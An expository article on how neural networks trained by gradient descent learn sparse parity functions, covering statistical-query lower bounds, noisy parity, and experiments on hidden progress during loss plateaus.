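# Learning sparse parities with gradient descent, and the progress that loss curves hide

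## The sparse parity task and how a network is trained on it

Sparse parity is a classification problem from theoretical computer science that machine-learning researchers now use to study how neural networks find structure in data. The input is a string of n bits. The label, yes or no, depends on whether an even or odd number of a few particular bits are switched on, and the learner has to work out from examples which bits those are. A few dozen examples usually contain enough information to identify the bits, but finding them can take an enormous amount of computation. Ordinary neural networks can learn small instances. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that they typically do so after a long stretch in which their measured error barely changes, even though the networks are making progress throughout. That finding made sparse parity relevant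 to the newer question of whether the abrupt gains in ability that people observe in large AI models come from equally abrupt changes inside the models.

### The task

*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) describes the task with a light bulb and n switches. Only k of the switches affect the bulb, and flipping any one of them toggles it, whatever the positions of the others. Someone sets all n switches at random, writes down their positions and whether the bulb is on, and repeats this m times. The task is to work out from these m records which k switches control the bulb.

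To write this as a formula, let each switch be a number x_i that equals +1 or −1, and let S be the set of the k positions that matter, the relevant bits. The label is their product:

y = product of x_i over all i in S

Each −1 among the relevant bits flips the sign of the product, so y is +1 when S contains an even number of −1s and −1 otherwise. If the bits are written as 0 and 1, this function is XOR. It is called a k-sparse parity, and k is its order. In the standard version, all 2^n possible inputs are equally likely.

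In an example with n = 4 and k = 2, switches 1 and 3 are the hidden pair. The learner knows that two switches matter, which leaves six possible pairs, and it can rule out every pair whose product doesn't match the label.

| Example | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Label y = x₁x₃ | Pairs that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,4}, {3,4} |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | {1,3}, {2,4} |
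| 3 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | {1,3} |

Three examples are enough here, but the method works only because the learner keeps a complete list of candidates, which gets long very quickly.

### Why a nearly right guess scores no better than a wrong one

It would be more efficient for a learner to start from a rough guess and improve it, but the accuracy of a guess doesn't show whether one of its bits is correct. Suppose the true label is x₁x₃. The guess {1,2} is half right. It predicts x₁x₂, which matches the label exactly when x₂ = x₃, on 8 of the 16 possible inputs. The guess {2,4} is entirely wrong, but it also matches the label on 8 of the 16 inputs, those where all four bits multiply to +1.

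The same holds for every n and k, and the proof in O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, takes only a few lines. Multiply the parity on a set S by the parity on another set S′. Any bit that belongs to both sets appears twice, and since (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1, it drops out. What remains is the product of the bits that belong to exactly one of the two sets. If the sets differ at all, at least one bit remains, and a product of one or more fair ±1 bits is +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half. Its average is therefore zero:

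average of (parity on S) × (parity on S′) = 1 if S = S′, and 0 otherwise

This average is the correlation between the two functions. It equals 1 minus twice the fraction of inputs on which they disagree, so zero correlation means they agree on exactly half the inputs. Different parities are called orthogonal because their correlation is zero.

A guess with k − 1 of the k bits right is therefore no more accurate than a guess with none right. Barak and colleagues point out that correlations do not reveal even how many of the guessed bits are correct. More data does not help either. Over 100 random examples, a wrong guess will typically match the label between 45 and 55 times, but this variation is due to chance, and a nearly right set is no more likely to score near the top of the range than a set with no correct bits.

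Most rules are far more forgiving. O'Donnell's example is the majority vote of three bits, which one can write as a weighted sum of parities:

majority = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

Each weight in such a sum is a Fourier coefficient, the correlation between the function and one parity. The coefficient of ½ on x₁ means that the majority agrees with x₁ on three quarters of all inputs. If the three voting bits were hidden among fifty, a learner could find them by testing each bit for correlation with the output. But a sparse parity has only one nonzero coefficient, the one on S itself, so no single bit correlates with the output, and neither does any combination of fewer bits than S contains.

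### Few examples, many candidates

With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 50·49·48/6 = 19,600 possible sets S. Identifying one of them takes about 14 bits of information, because 2^14 is 16,384. Each example supplies at most one bit, its label, so a learner needs at least about 14 examples. Bhattacharyya, Gadekar and Rajgopal (2015), in *On learning k-parities with and without noise*, give the argument for a matching upper bound: each example that is not redundant with the earlier ones cuts the number of remaining candidates by a factor of about two. After 14 examples, one or two wrong sets will probably remain. After 24, the chance that any wrong set remains is below 1 in 800.

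In general the number of candidates is "n choose k", which for small k grows like n^k. The number of examples needed grows much more slowly, like the logarithm of that number, or roughly k log n. Going from 50 switches to 100 at k = 3 multiplies the number of candidates by about eight, to 161,700, but raises the information needed by only about three bits.

A computer can check 161,700 sets quickly. But with n = 1,000 and k = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 sets. Around a hundred examples would still be enough to identify the right one, but a machine that checked a billion sets per second would need about eight million years to check them all.

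Researchers call this mismatch a computational-statistical gap. The data suffice to determine the answer, but no known method finds it in reasonable time. Such gaps are common in statistics. A standard example, described in Wein's *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025), is finding a group of mutually connected nodes hidden in a random network of n nodes. Exhaustive search can pick out the group once it has somewhat more than 2 log₂ n members, whereas the known fast algorithms need on the order of √n. In a network of a million nodes, those thresholds are about 40 and roughly 1,000 members. Wein calls the problem "possible-but-hard" for group sizes between these thresholds. Brute-force search proves that a solution is possible, but the evidence that finding it is hard is usually that many people have failed to find a better method, together with proofs that cover restricted families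 of algorithms.

Sparse parities can be learned faster than by exhaustive search. Bhattacharyya, Gadekar and Rajgopal describe an algorithm, due to Dan Spielman, that also needs only about k log n examples but takes roughly "n choose k/2" steps. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, this cuts the running time from eight million years to a few hours. The algorithm only halves the exponent, so at k = 20 it would again take eight million years.

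A learner with more data can also find the rule much faster by Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving systems of linear equations. Each example is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, with one unknown per switch (1 if the switch matters, 0 if not). According to Bhattacharyya, Gadekar and colleagues (2015), in *On the Hardness of Learning Sparse Parities*, about n random examples make the solution unique with high probability. However, the method does not benefit from a small k. With fewer equations than unknowns, many solutions fit, and elimination may return one that involves a large share of the switches even when the true rule involves three, as *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* explains.

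A worse weakness of elimination is that it cannot cope with errors. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) describes it as brittle because a small amount of random noise in the equations makes it fail. Edelman and colleagues report a widely held conjecture that any method able to tolerate a constant fraction of wrong labels needs computation that grows like n raised to some constant multiple of k. Nobody has proved this for all algorithms, but proofs exist for some restricted classes, including learners that work only with averages over the data, which is the class that matters for neural networks.

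### Training a network on the task

Research on this task usually uses a two-layer network. The first layer has r neurons, where r is the network's width. Each neuron has one adjustable number, called a weight, for each of the n input bits. It multiplies each bit by its weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. This function is usually the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The second layer multiplies each neuron's output by another adjustable weight, then adds the products and a constant. The sign of the total is the predicted label.

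Such a network can represent a parity with very little machinery. For the hidden pair {1,3}, two neurons do it:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₃) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₃) − 1

If x₁ and x₃ are equal, one of the two neurons outputs 2 and the total is +1. If they differ, both output 0 and the total is −1. The weights on bits 2 and 4 are zero. Barak and colleagues give k ReLU neurons as the minimum for a parity of order k, so a network with hundreds of neurons has more than enough. The hard part is finding the weights. Training normally starts with random weights on all n inputs, and these are no larger on average for the relevant inputs than for the others.

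Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the output f(x) fits the correct label y. A common choice is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), which is zero when the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1, and grows as the output moves in the wrong direction. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves the weights a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient, then computes the gradient again and repeats.

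Ideally the gradient would be an average over all possible inputs, the population gradient. At n = 50 there are about 10^15 of them, so in practice the computer draws a batch of B random examples and averages over those. This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. In the form Barak and colleagues use, each of the T training steps replaces the weights θ by

(1 − λ)·θ − η·g

where g is the gradient averaged over the batch and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The factor (1 − λ) is weight decay. It shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight that the gradient does not keep pushing up will fade.

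Because g is an average over examples, SGD adjusts the weights according to how various quantities correlate with the label on average, and orthogonality makes most of these correlations zero. SGD does not eliminate candidates, as in the table above, or solve equations. The natural comparison for a network is therefore the proven lower bound for learners that use averages, which is on the order of n^k queries when each average has limited accuracy.

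Experimenters supply the examples in two ways. In online training every batch is fresh, so T steps use T·B examples and more training time also means more data. At n = 50 the network almost never sees the same input twice, so it has no repeated examples to memorize. In offline training the experimenter draws m examples once and the network goes over them repeatedly, so the amount of data and the amount of training can be varied separately. A network trained this way can fit its finite sample through incidental patterns spread across many irrelevant bits and still miss the rule, as *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes. In offline experiments, experimenters therefore measure accuracy on held-out examples separately from accuracy on the training set.

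### Why researchers chose this task

Sparse parity is an artificial task, but it lets an experimenter set a known difficulty in advance. The number of candidate sets follows from n and k, and the lower bound for learners that use averages follows from that number. Exhaustive search gives an upper bound for comparison. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025), which tests a modified training method, uses 400 bits with k = 2, 100 bits with k = 3 and 50 bits with k = 4. These settings have about 80,000, 160,000 and 230,000 candidate sets, so the number to search differs by less than a factor of three despite the large differences in input length.

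Barak and colleagues also chose sparse parity because it can isolate the difficulty of search. When a larger network or a longer training run suddenly succeeds, it is often unclear whether the smaller network or shorter run lacked data, capacity or enough training to find the solution. With sparse parity, the search can remain hard even when data and capacity are ample, and uniformly random inputs contain no easier pattern for the network to learn first. The task also has some generality, because every function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, as in the majority example.

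Finally, the experimenter knows S, and so can compare the weights on relevant bits with the rest at any step of training, even before the loss begins to fall. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) uses 40 bits, k = 3 and a width of 1,000, so 3,000 of the 40,000 first-layer weights connect to relevant bits.

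## Why parity is hard for statistical-query learners

The lower bound for learners that work with averages comes from the statistical-query (SQ) model, which Michael Kearns introduced in 1998 to design learning algorithms that tolerate errors in the data. An SQ learner queries the average of some quantity over the whole data distribution and gets an answer that may be slightly off, without ever seeing an individual example. Gradient descent works in much the same way, so a limit on SQ learners strongly suggests a similar limit for neural networks. It doesn't prove one, because some very odd networks provably get around the SQ limit.

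### The model

*Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) defines a query as a function q(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, together with a tolerance τ. An oracle can reply with any number within τ of the true average of q(x, y).

Suppose the learner queries the average of x₁x₃·y with tolerance 0.1. If bits 1 and 3 are the relevant pair, the true average is 1 and the reply is at least 0.9. If any other pair is relevant, the true average is 0 and the reply is between −0.1 and 0.1. So one query is enough to tell whether {1,3} is the relevant pair. The learner can base each query on earlier replies and use arbitrarily complicated functions.

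The tolerance represents a limited supply of data. An average over roughly 1/τ² random examples is usually within τ of the true value, so a learner with examples can imitate an SQ learner by averaging over a sample. A tolerance of 0.1 corresponds to a few hundred examples, and a tolerance of 0.001 to a million or more.

Label errors do little harm to an SQ learner. Flipping each label with probability 0.1 multiplies every correlation with the label by 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8, and a learner that knows the error rate can divide by 0.8 to recover the original correlation. Kearns proved that any efficient SQ learner can be converted into an efficient learner from examples with random label errors. Many common learning algorithms fit the SQ model, including, according to Edelman and colleagues, noisy versions of gradient descent.

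### How many parities one query can test

The bound for parities follows from the orthogonality of different parities. To begin with, only part of a query depends on the label. Any q(x, y) splits into

q(x, y) = a(x) + y·h(x)

where a(x) is half the sum of q(x, +1) and q(x, −1), and h(x) is half their difference. The learner knows how the inputs are distributed, so it can work out the average of a(x) without help. Everything it learns from the reply concerns the average of y·h(x), which is the correlation between h and the hidden parity.

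Now write h as a weighted sum of parities, as with the majority vote earlier. The weights are the correlations between h and each parity. If one squares this sum and averages over all inputs, the products of different parities average to zero, and what remains is

sum over all S of (correlation of h with the parity on S)² = average of h² ≤ 1

The last step holds because h lies between −1 and 1. The majority of three bits has four nonzero correlations, each of size ½, and their squares add up to 1. A query can thus test several parities at once, but only by correlating less with each.

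So at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation of size τ or more with any one query. With τ = 0.1 that is 100 parities, since 101 would push the sum of squared correlations to 1.01, above its limit of 1. Suppose the oracle replies as if the correlation were zero whenever its tolerance allows. Each such reply rules out at most 100 candidates, and the learner has to keep asking until only one is left. For n = 50 and k = 3 there are 19,600 candidates, so the learner needs at least 196 queries. For k = 10 there are about 10.3 billion, and it needs about 100 million queries.

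Aiming for 55% accuracy instead of perfection reduces the number of queries needed by at most one. A predictor that is right on 55% of inputs has a correlation of 0.1 with the label, and by the same sum at most 100 parities can have that correlation with a given predictor. Most parities are hard to learn, not just a few exceptional ones. After 19 queries at k = 3, at most 1,900 of the 19,600 candidates could have forced a nonzero reply. If the target is among the other 90%, the learner may have received no information.

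Finer tolerance weakens the bound. At τ = 1/140, a single query could in principle respond to all 19,600 parities of order 3. But estimating an average that accurately takes on the order of 19,600 examples, so the learner saves queries only by using more data. Network width and luck are part of the same tradeoff, as a later section describes. About n^k queries always suffice, because exhaustive search is itself an SQ method that tests one candidate per query and needs only constant tolerance.

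Researchers usually state the general result in terms of the SQ dimension. Reyzin defines it as the largest number d such that the class of possible targets contains d functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/d in size. The class of all parities on n bits has SQ dimension 2^n, and the k-sparse parities alone include "n choose k" mutually uncorrelated functions. Reyzin reports a 1994 theorem by Blum, Furst and colleagues that learning requires at least (dτ² − 1)/2 queries. At d = 19,600 and τ = 0.1 this gives 98 queries, half the figure above, because the theorem also covers functions that are only nearly uncorrelated. The theorem also shows that classes other than parity are hard to learn. A decision tree with n nodes can compute a parity of about log n bits, so the SQ dimension of decision trees also grows faster than any fixed power of n.

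### Gradient descent as a series of queries

Each entry of the population gradient is the average of a function of the input and the label, so it is a statistical query. A network with 50 inputs and 1,000 neurons has 50,000 first-layer weights, so each training step amounts to 50,000 queries on that layer.

Edelman and colleagues prove their version of the bound by comparing a training run on the real labels with a run whose target is zero everywhere. In the second run, the path of the weights contains no information about S. The gradients of the two runs differ only through correlations with the hidden parity, which are tiny for most parities. An error of size τ in each gradient entry can cancel this difference, so that the weights in the real run follow the same path as in the zero-target run.

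The bound is loose for a network of this size. At τ = 0.1 and k = 3 it requires 196 queries, and the network makes more than that in its first step. Even at k = 10 it requires only about 2,000 steps. The count assumes that each of the 50,000 gradient entries tests a different hundred parities, but the entries for one neuron are closely related. So the bound explains how the required number of queries grows with n and k, but it cannot by itself explain why a particular small instance takes as long as it does.

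The SQ limit also leaves open which features of the loss surface make training hard. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, studied this in tree tensor networks, a simplified class of models that can represent parities and are subject to the same limit. They proved that every local minimum with the smallest possible weights is a global minimum. But for parity on n inputs, they found extremely flat saddle points, where the loss falls in some direction but so gradually that the first n/2 or so orders of its expansion show no decrease.

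### Where real training departs from the model

The SQ proof lets an adversary choose the errors in the replies, whereas real gradient noise comes from random sampling. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, point out that for this reason the classical result does not apply directly to standard gradient descent or SGD. A theorem by Ke Yang, reported by Reyzin, closes part of this gap. It covers learners that receive actual averages over fresh random samples, with one yes/no query per sample. Even without adversarial errors, such a learner needs a total number of examples on the order of the SQ dimension, which for k = 3 and n = 50 is again on the order of 20,000.

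Shoshani and Shamir also object that the bound concerns the worst parity for a given algorithm, so it does not show that any particular parity is hard. For sparse parities, a symmetry argument mostly answers this objection. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, note that random starting weights treat all input positions alike. A network that fails on a randomly chosen set S will therefore also fail on any given set of the same size. The argument does not work when k = n, because there is only one such parity, so that case needs separate proofs.

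The most serious departure from the statistical-query model is that SGD computes its gradients from a limited number of individual examples. Abbe and Sandon constructed a network whose starting weights make training run a chosen program. Each SGD step uses a single example, and the resulting weight changes store information and execute the program's next step. Such a network can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including one that learns parities, and it tolerates a modest amount of noise in the gradients. Full gradient descent cannot do this. If the gradient averages over all inputs, exponentially small random noise is enough to keep any network of reasonable size from learning a random parity in a reasonable number of steps. Abbe and Sandon attribute the difference to averaging, which mixes information from different examples that SGD can access in detail one at a time.

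Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, worked out where one regime ends and the other begins. The answer depends on the batch size B and the precision ρ, the size of the rounding steps in the gradient. Each example contributes a share of 1/B to a batch average. If ρ is below 1/(8B), the average still reveals exactly how many examples in the batch have a given property, and a suitable network can use such counts to recover a single example:

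1. It counts how many examples in a batch begin with a certain string of bits.
2. If several do, it picks the next bit at random in proportion to the counts, and repeats with the longer string on a new batch.
3. Once exactly one example in a batch matches, the counts for the remaining positions spell out the rest of that example, label included.

With enough examples recovered this way, the network can run any algorithm on them. Yang's theorem does not rule this out, because the procedure queries the same batch many times.

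If B is instead much larger than (log n)/ρ², the rounding hides all information about individual examples, and SGD can learn only what an SQ learner can. With gradients rounded to steps of 1/1,024, the trick works for batches of fewer than 128 examples, and the SQ limit is certain to apply only for batches well above a million. The theorems don't settle what happens in the wide range between, which includes many practical batch sizes.

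These networks rule out a general theorem that SGD on any network obeys the SQ bound. They give little reason to conclude that parity is easy for SGD, since nobody trains networks like them. A useful theorem has to assume some property that ordinary networks have and these contrived ones lack.

In *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) study plain SGD with one example per step and no added noise. When the first-layer weights are barely aligned with the relevant directions of the input, the population gradient is very weak and sampling noise dominates each step. The weights then drift much like a random walk, which in n dimensions stays almost perpendicular to any fixed direction, with an alignment of about 1/√n. The proof requires that rare, unusually large gradients do not dominate the movement. Barzilai and Shamir measure this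 with the gradient condition number, which becomes infinite for Abbe and Sandon's construction.

A close analogue of sparse parity is a product of k smooth functions, each of which depends on a different direction of the input. Plain SGD needs roughly n^(k−1) steps to make progress on it, as long as the condition number stays bounded and the network is narrow compared with n. This analysis assumes Gaussian inputs rather than ±1 bits, so it is strong evidence that sparse parity is similarly hard, but not a proof.

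Barzilai and Shamir also give cases in which SQ reasoning is too pessimistic, such as a parity of order 1, where the label equals one of the n bits. SGD on a suitable sparsely connected network finds that bit after about log n steps, but the SQ bound predicts a complexity that grows like a power of n when tolerance is measured by the overall length of the gradient error. The bound is too pessimistic because it allows an adversary to put all the error on the single gradient entry that contains the signal, whereas sampling noise spreads evenly over all the entries.

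### Learning parities from noisy labels

Gaussian elimination is not subject to the SQ bound because it uses the exact label of each example rather than averages. It is brittle under label errors because it adds equations together to remove unknowns, and a sum is wrong whenever an odd number of its equations are wrong. If 5% of labels are wrong, the sum of two equations is correct 90.5% of the time, but the sum of twenty is correct only 56% of the time. A learner could instead keep drawing new sets of examples until elimination succeeds on a set with no wrong labels. Fifty examples are all correct about 8% of the time, so this works for n = 50, but at n = 1,000 the chance is about 5 in 10^23.

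Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found a faster algorithm, which Reyzin describes as running in time 2^(O(n/log n)), against 2^n for a search through all parities. It adds only a few equations at a time. With an enormous supply of examples, the learner can find pairs that agree on a whole block of input bits, and adding such a pair removes the block. After a few rounds, only one unknown remains in each sum, and a majority vote over many such sums gives its value despite the errors.

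The algorithm runs in polynomial time with noisy labels when the parity involves only the first log n · log log n bits, a class that no efficient SQ learner can learn. Reyzin calls this class artificial, but it shows that a method can tolerate label errors without being limited to averages, as SQ learners are.

When k is small, searching through the sparse sets is usually faster. The search still works with noisy labels because, at a 5% error rate, the parity of the true set has a correlation of 0.9 with the labels, while the parity of every other set has a correlation of zero. Gregory Valiant used fast matrix multiplication to reduce the running time from about n^k to about n^(0.8k). The exponent still grows in proportion to k, as the conjecture about noisy sparse parity predicts.

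Limited memory can make parity hard to learn even when the labels are noiseless. Gaussian elimination stores about n equations of n bits each. Kol, Raz and Tal proved in 2017 that once k grows somewhat with n, learners who see a stream of examples need either memory that grows faster than n or more than polynomially many examples. In a related result, Abbe and Sandon showed that SGD fails to learn random parities if it stores each weight in few bits and updates too few weights at each step.

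The conjecture that noisy sparse parity is hard for every algorithm rests mainly on failed attempts to find a fast method. Autumn 2026 brought progress on a close relative, learning with errors (LWE), in which the learner solves linear equations with small random errors, modulo some number q. Noisy parity is the case q = 2. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm that needs barely more than n examples, but only for prime moduli that grow with n. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November an AI system at Anthropic discovered a quantum algorithm for structured versions of LWE that underlie much of the new "post-quantum" cryptography. The quantum algorithm is far faster than cryptographers had thought possible, though impractical in its present form.

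Neither result covers noisy parity, but together they make a long record of failed attempts weaker evidence for the conjecture than it was a year earlier. That is a reason to be less confident in the conjecture. The SQ bound is unaffected because its proof uses only orthogonality and the restriction to averages.

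## What happens when ordinary networks are trained on sparse parity

The SQ bound limits how quickly a network can learn a sparse parity, but it doesn't guarantee that an ordinary network will learn one. Edelman points out in *Studies in feature learning through the lens of sparse Boolean functions* that earlier proofs that networks could learn sparse parities assumed an input distribution that made the task easier. Barak and colleagues kept the inputs uniformly random, trained standard networks in the standard way, and found that they learned the task.

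### Which networks learned

Barak and colleagues ran their main experiments on inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits, with k = 2, 3 and 4. They tested fifteen network configurations with batch sizes at every power of two from 1 to 1,024, three losses (hinge, square and cross-entropy) and three kinds of random starting weights (uniform, Gaussian and random signs), for a total of 13,365 combinations.

Six of the configurations were two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons, using either the ReLU or the k-th power as the nonlinear function. Others were much stranger. One was a single neuron that takes the sine of a weighted sum of the inputs. For k = 3 it can represent the parity exactly, with a weight of −π/2 on each relevant bit and zero on the rest:

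f(x) = sin(−(π/2)·(x₁ + x₂ + x₃))

Flipping any one of the three bits changes the sum by 2, which shifts the sine by half a period and reverses its sign. Another configuration, the PolyNet, multiplies together k weighted sums of the inputs, so it represents the parity if each sum picks out a different relevant bit.

Every combination succeeded, meaning that for at least one of four learning rates between 0.001 and 1, at least 20% of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. Barak and colleagues measured accuracy on 8,192 test examples.

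This is a demanding test of each successful run, because no network gets 8,192 random labels right by luck. It is a lenient test of reliability, since five successes in 25 are enough and the learning rate is chosen after seeing the results. The result therefore shows that networks can learn sparse parity without depending on one particular architecture, loss or batch size, but not that a given run will usually succeed.

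Three further configurations met the same standard only with batches of at least 16 examples. Two were two-layer networks with exactly k neurons, the fewest that can represent the parity. The third was a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Barak and colleagues trained it with Adam, a variant of SGD that rescales each weight's step based on the size of its recent gradients.

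### The plateau and the growth of learning time

Almost all the training curves had the same shape. For most of the run, the error stayed close to that of random guessing, and then it fell quickly to zero. During the plateau, the error alone gave no indication that the network was about to learn. Since training was online, the network also saw most of its examples during the plateau.

The two exceptions were the networks with 100 and 1,000 neurons that used the k-th power, where the error fell at a fairly steady rate from the start. A plateau is therefore typical of learning sparse parity by gradient descent, but not inevitable.

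For small inputs, Barak and colleagues found that the number of steps to convergence grew roughly as

steps ≈ c · n^(αk)

where c and α are small constants that depend on the architecture. The formula is a power law in n whose exponent rises in proportion to k. If α were 1, doubling the input length would multiply the learning time by 4 at k = 2, by 8 at k = 3 and by 16 at k = 4. This is the same form as the lower bound for SQ learners, and it is why the paper's subtitle places SGD "near the computational limit".

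However, the power law doesn't hold at larger n, where learning takes longer than the trend from smaller inputs predicts. The evidence for near-optimal scaling therefore comes from small instances, and one can't safely extend the fitted line to, say, a thousand bits.

### Higher orders and other optimizers

Later experiments extend the original study in different ways, but none repeats the same setup at a larger scale. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* uses up to 400 input bits, but only with k = 2 and a fixed dataset. Two studies from October 2026 increase k instead.

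In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) made about half of the input bits relevant and ran over 50,000 training runs with Adam and a close variant. With 8,000 training examples and at most 10,000 steps, a three-layer network without attention reliably learned parities of order 8 on 16 bits. With ten times as many examples, it learned order 11 on 22 bits. The Transformer did much worse on fresh data, failing above 10 bits for reasons related to the effects of repeating data. Paren left out plain SGD because it is very sensitive to the learning rate and has a reputation for doing badly on parity. This need not conflict with the 2022 results, since those required only one of four learning rates to work.

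In *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, Zhang and Liu (2026) compared three optimizers: SGD with momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next), Adam, and Muon, a newer one that balances the update across the directions of a whole weight matrix. They trained a network with 64 hidden neurons on parities of every order from 1 to 20. The inputs were 32 noisy real numbers instead of clean bits, and each number carried information about one of the factors, so there were no irrelevant inputs.

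| Order of the parity | Momentum SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | high | high | high |
| 10 | 84.8% | 78.1% | 75.0% |
| 11 | 63.4% | 55.8% | 52.3% |
| 13–20 | near 50% | near 50% | near 50% |

For orders 13 to 20, an ideal predictor that knew how the data were generated would still have been right on 90% to 99% of examples, so noise in the inputs does not explain the failures. All three optimizers can fail to learn a high-order parity even when there is no hidden set of bits to find, at least at this width and within this training budget. The number of candidate sets therefore can't be the only source of difficulty. The ranking of the optimizers is less certain, because it is based on three random seeds, which Zhang and Liu also used to choose the learning rates.

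The same paper has a task with 3,124 inputs, of which only 80 carried information about the label. For half of the examples, the label could not be predicted from any product of fewer than four of the hidden factors in the chain that decided it. On those examples, all twenty optimizer configurations tried scored between 49.9% and 50.5%. Zhang and Liu then froze the first-layer weights on the irrelevant inputs at their random starting values and trained the rest as before. Accuracy rose to 70.6% with momentum SGD, 68.5% with Adam and 69.0% with Muon.

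The network still received the irrelevant inputs in these runs, so learning had failed earlier because the network adapted its weights to them, not because they were present. With only 8,192 training examples, there are many chance correlations to adapt to. It isn't clear what the improved networks computed, since nobody has yet checked whether they rely on the fourth-order product. The experimenters also had to know which inputs were irrelevant, which a learner is supposed to find out for itself.

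### Could it be random search?

None of this explains how the networks find the relevant bits. An obvious guess is that they find them by chance. Each batch is a random sample, so each step moves the weights partly at random. If the average gradient contains nothing useful, the weights might drift until they happen to land near a solution. The loss would then stay flat for a long time and suddenly fall, as observed.

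The learning times alone don't rule out random search. The hardest setting in the main experiments, n = 30 and k = 4, has 27,405 candidate sets. A search that tested one random set per step would find the correct one within 100,000 steps about 97% of the time.

Barak and colleagues therefore tested another prediction of random search, that some runs should finish very early. If every step has the same small chance of success, a run is more likely to finish on the first step than on any later one. In a million runs, about 67,000 (6.7%) would finish in less than a tenth of the median time, and about 6,900 in less than a hundredth. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials of one setup, and none succeeded much earlier than the median.

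If a random search had several stages, each taking a random amount of time, the total time would vary less and very early finishes would be rare. But the network would have to keep what it found in earlier stages, and it can't do that by comparing the accuracy of different guesses, because a set with k − 1 correct bits scores no better than one with none. It would need some other signal of partial progress, and a search guided by that signal would no longer be random.

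The effect of the starting weights is also evidence against random search. Barak and colleagues trained networks repeatedly from the same starting weights with different random batches. These runs had similar loss curves and finished at similar times, whereas runs from different starting weights differed much more. The starting weights therefore largely determine how long learning takes. If the randomness of the batches drove the search, runs from the same starting weights would soon diverge and finish at unrelated times.

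Lucky starting weights are also unlikely to explain why some networks learn quickly, although that result doesn't rule them out. According to Barak and colleagues, the probability that a network starts close to a solution shrinks exponentially with n. As a rough illustration, suppose each of 30 weights has an even chance of being suitably large or small. Then only about one start in a billion would be close to the solution, which is far too few to explain successes in a fifth of all runs.

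The networks with 10 neurons, and even those with one, have to change their first-layer weights to learn the parity. A network could leave those weights fixed if it started with so many random neurons that some combination of them already computed the parity, since training would then only have to find that combination in the second layer. Edelman notes that this would take a number of neurons that grows like n raised to a multiple of k, which is far more than these networks have.

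The learning time also depends on k, which is evidence against random search. The same ReLU network, trained by the same method on inputs of the same length, learns a parity of order 2 faster than one of order 3, and order 3 faster than order 4. A random search that didn't favor small sets would have to consider all 2^n sets of bits, more than a billion at n = 30, whatever the value of k. Standard starting weights are spread over all the inputs and don't favor sparse solutions. This argument applies to the ReLU networks but not to configurations that have k built in, such as the PolyNet with its k factors.

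Edelman also treats the bend at larger n as evidence against random search. The number of candidate sets of size 3 grows by a factor of 9.5 when n goes from 10 to 20 and by a factor of 8.7 when n goes from 20 to 40, and the factor approaches 8 as n keeps doubling. So on a log-log plot of search time against n, the curve for random search gets slightly less steep, while the curve for the networks gets steeper. This is probably the weakest of the four arguments, since whatever causes the bend might also slow a random search.

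In more recent experiments by Paren, the network that learned a parity of order 11 on 22 bits had 705,432 candidate sets to choose from and at most 10,000 training steps. Testing one set per step would have found the right one about 1.4% of the time. A network with many neurons could perhaps test many sets at once, so this result is only suggestive.

*A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) looks at the role of noise more directly, using a training method that adds random noise to every step. On k-sparse parity, the error generally went from high to low as the noise decreased. If the network found the solution through random motion, we would expect less noise to make it do worse. The networks therefore don't depend on a lot of noise, though a moderate amount did reduce the number of training examples they needed.

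Together, the million runs and the effect of the starting weights are strong evidence against blind search. However, this evidence comes only from when runs finish and how their losses move, so it doesn't show what guides the weights during the plateau. A small but consistent difference between the gradients on relevant and irrelevant bits guides them.

### Noisy labels and Gaussian elimination

Ordinary networks might also use a faster method than search, perhaps a version of Gaussian elimination, which solves noiseless parities quickly. Theoretical work on SGD with small batches shows that some contrived networks can simulate any efficient algorithm, including elimination.

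Barak and colleagues flipped training labels at random and found that networks still learned the parity when as many as 49% of the labels were wrong. At that rate the labels are almost pure noise, and even a perfect predictor would agree with only 51% of them.

Elimination already struggles when 5% of labels are wrong, and it would fail under these conditions. The sum of just two equations would be correct 50.02% of the time, and at n = 50 the chance of drawing 50 correct labels in a row is about 2 in 10^15.

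A method based on averages can still work at this error rate. Every correlation with the label shrinks to a fiftieth of its size, so the learner needs about 2,500 times as many examples to detect it as reliably.

The experiment shows only that networks don't use elimination when the labels are noisy. They could still use it on clean labels and switch to another method when it fails. But the training procedure is identical in both cases and nothing in it checks for errors, so a single mechanism that works in both is a much simpler explanation. The noisy runs are not evidence against random search, because testing each set on enough examples would still distinguish the right one.

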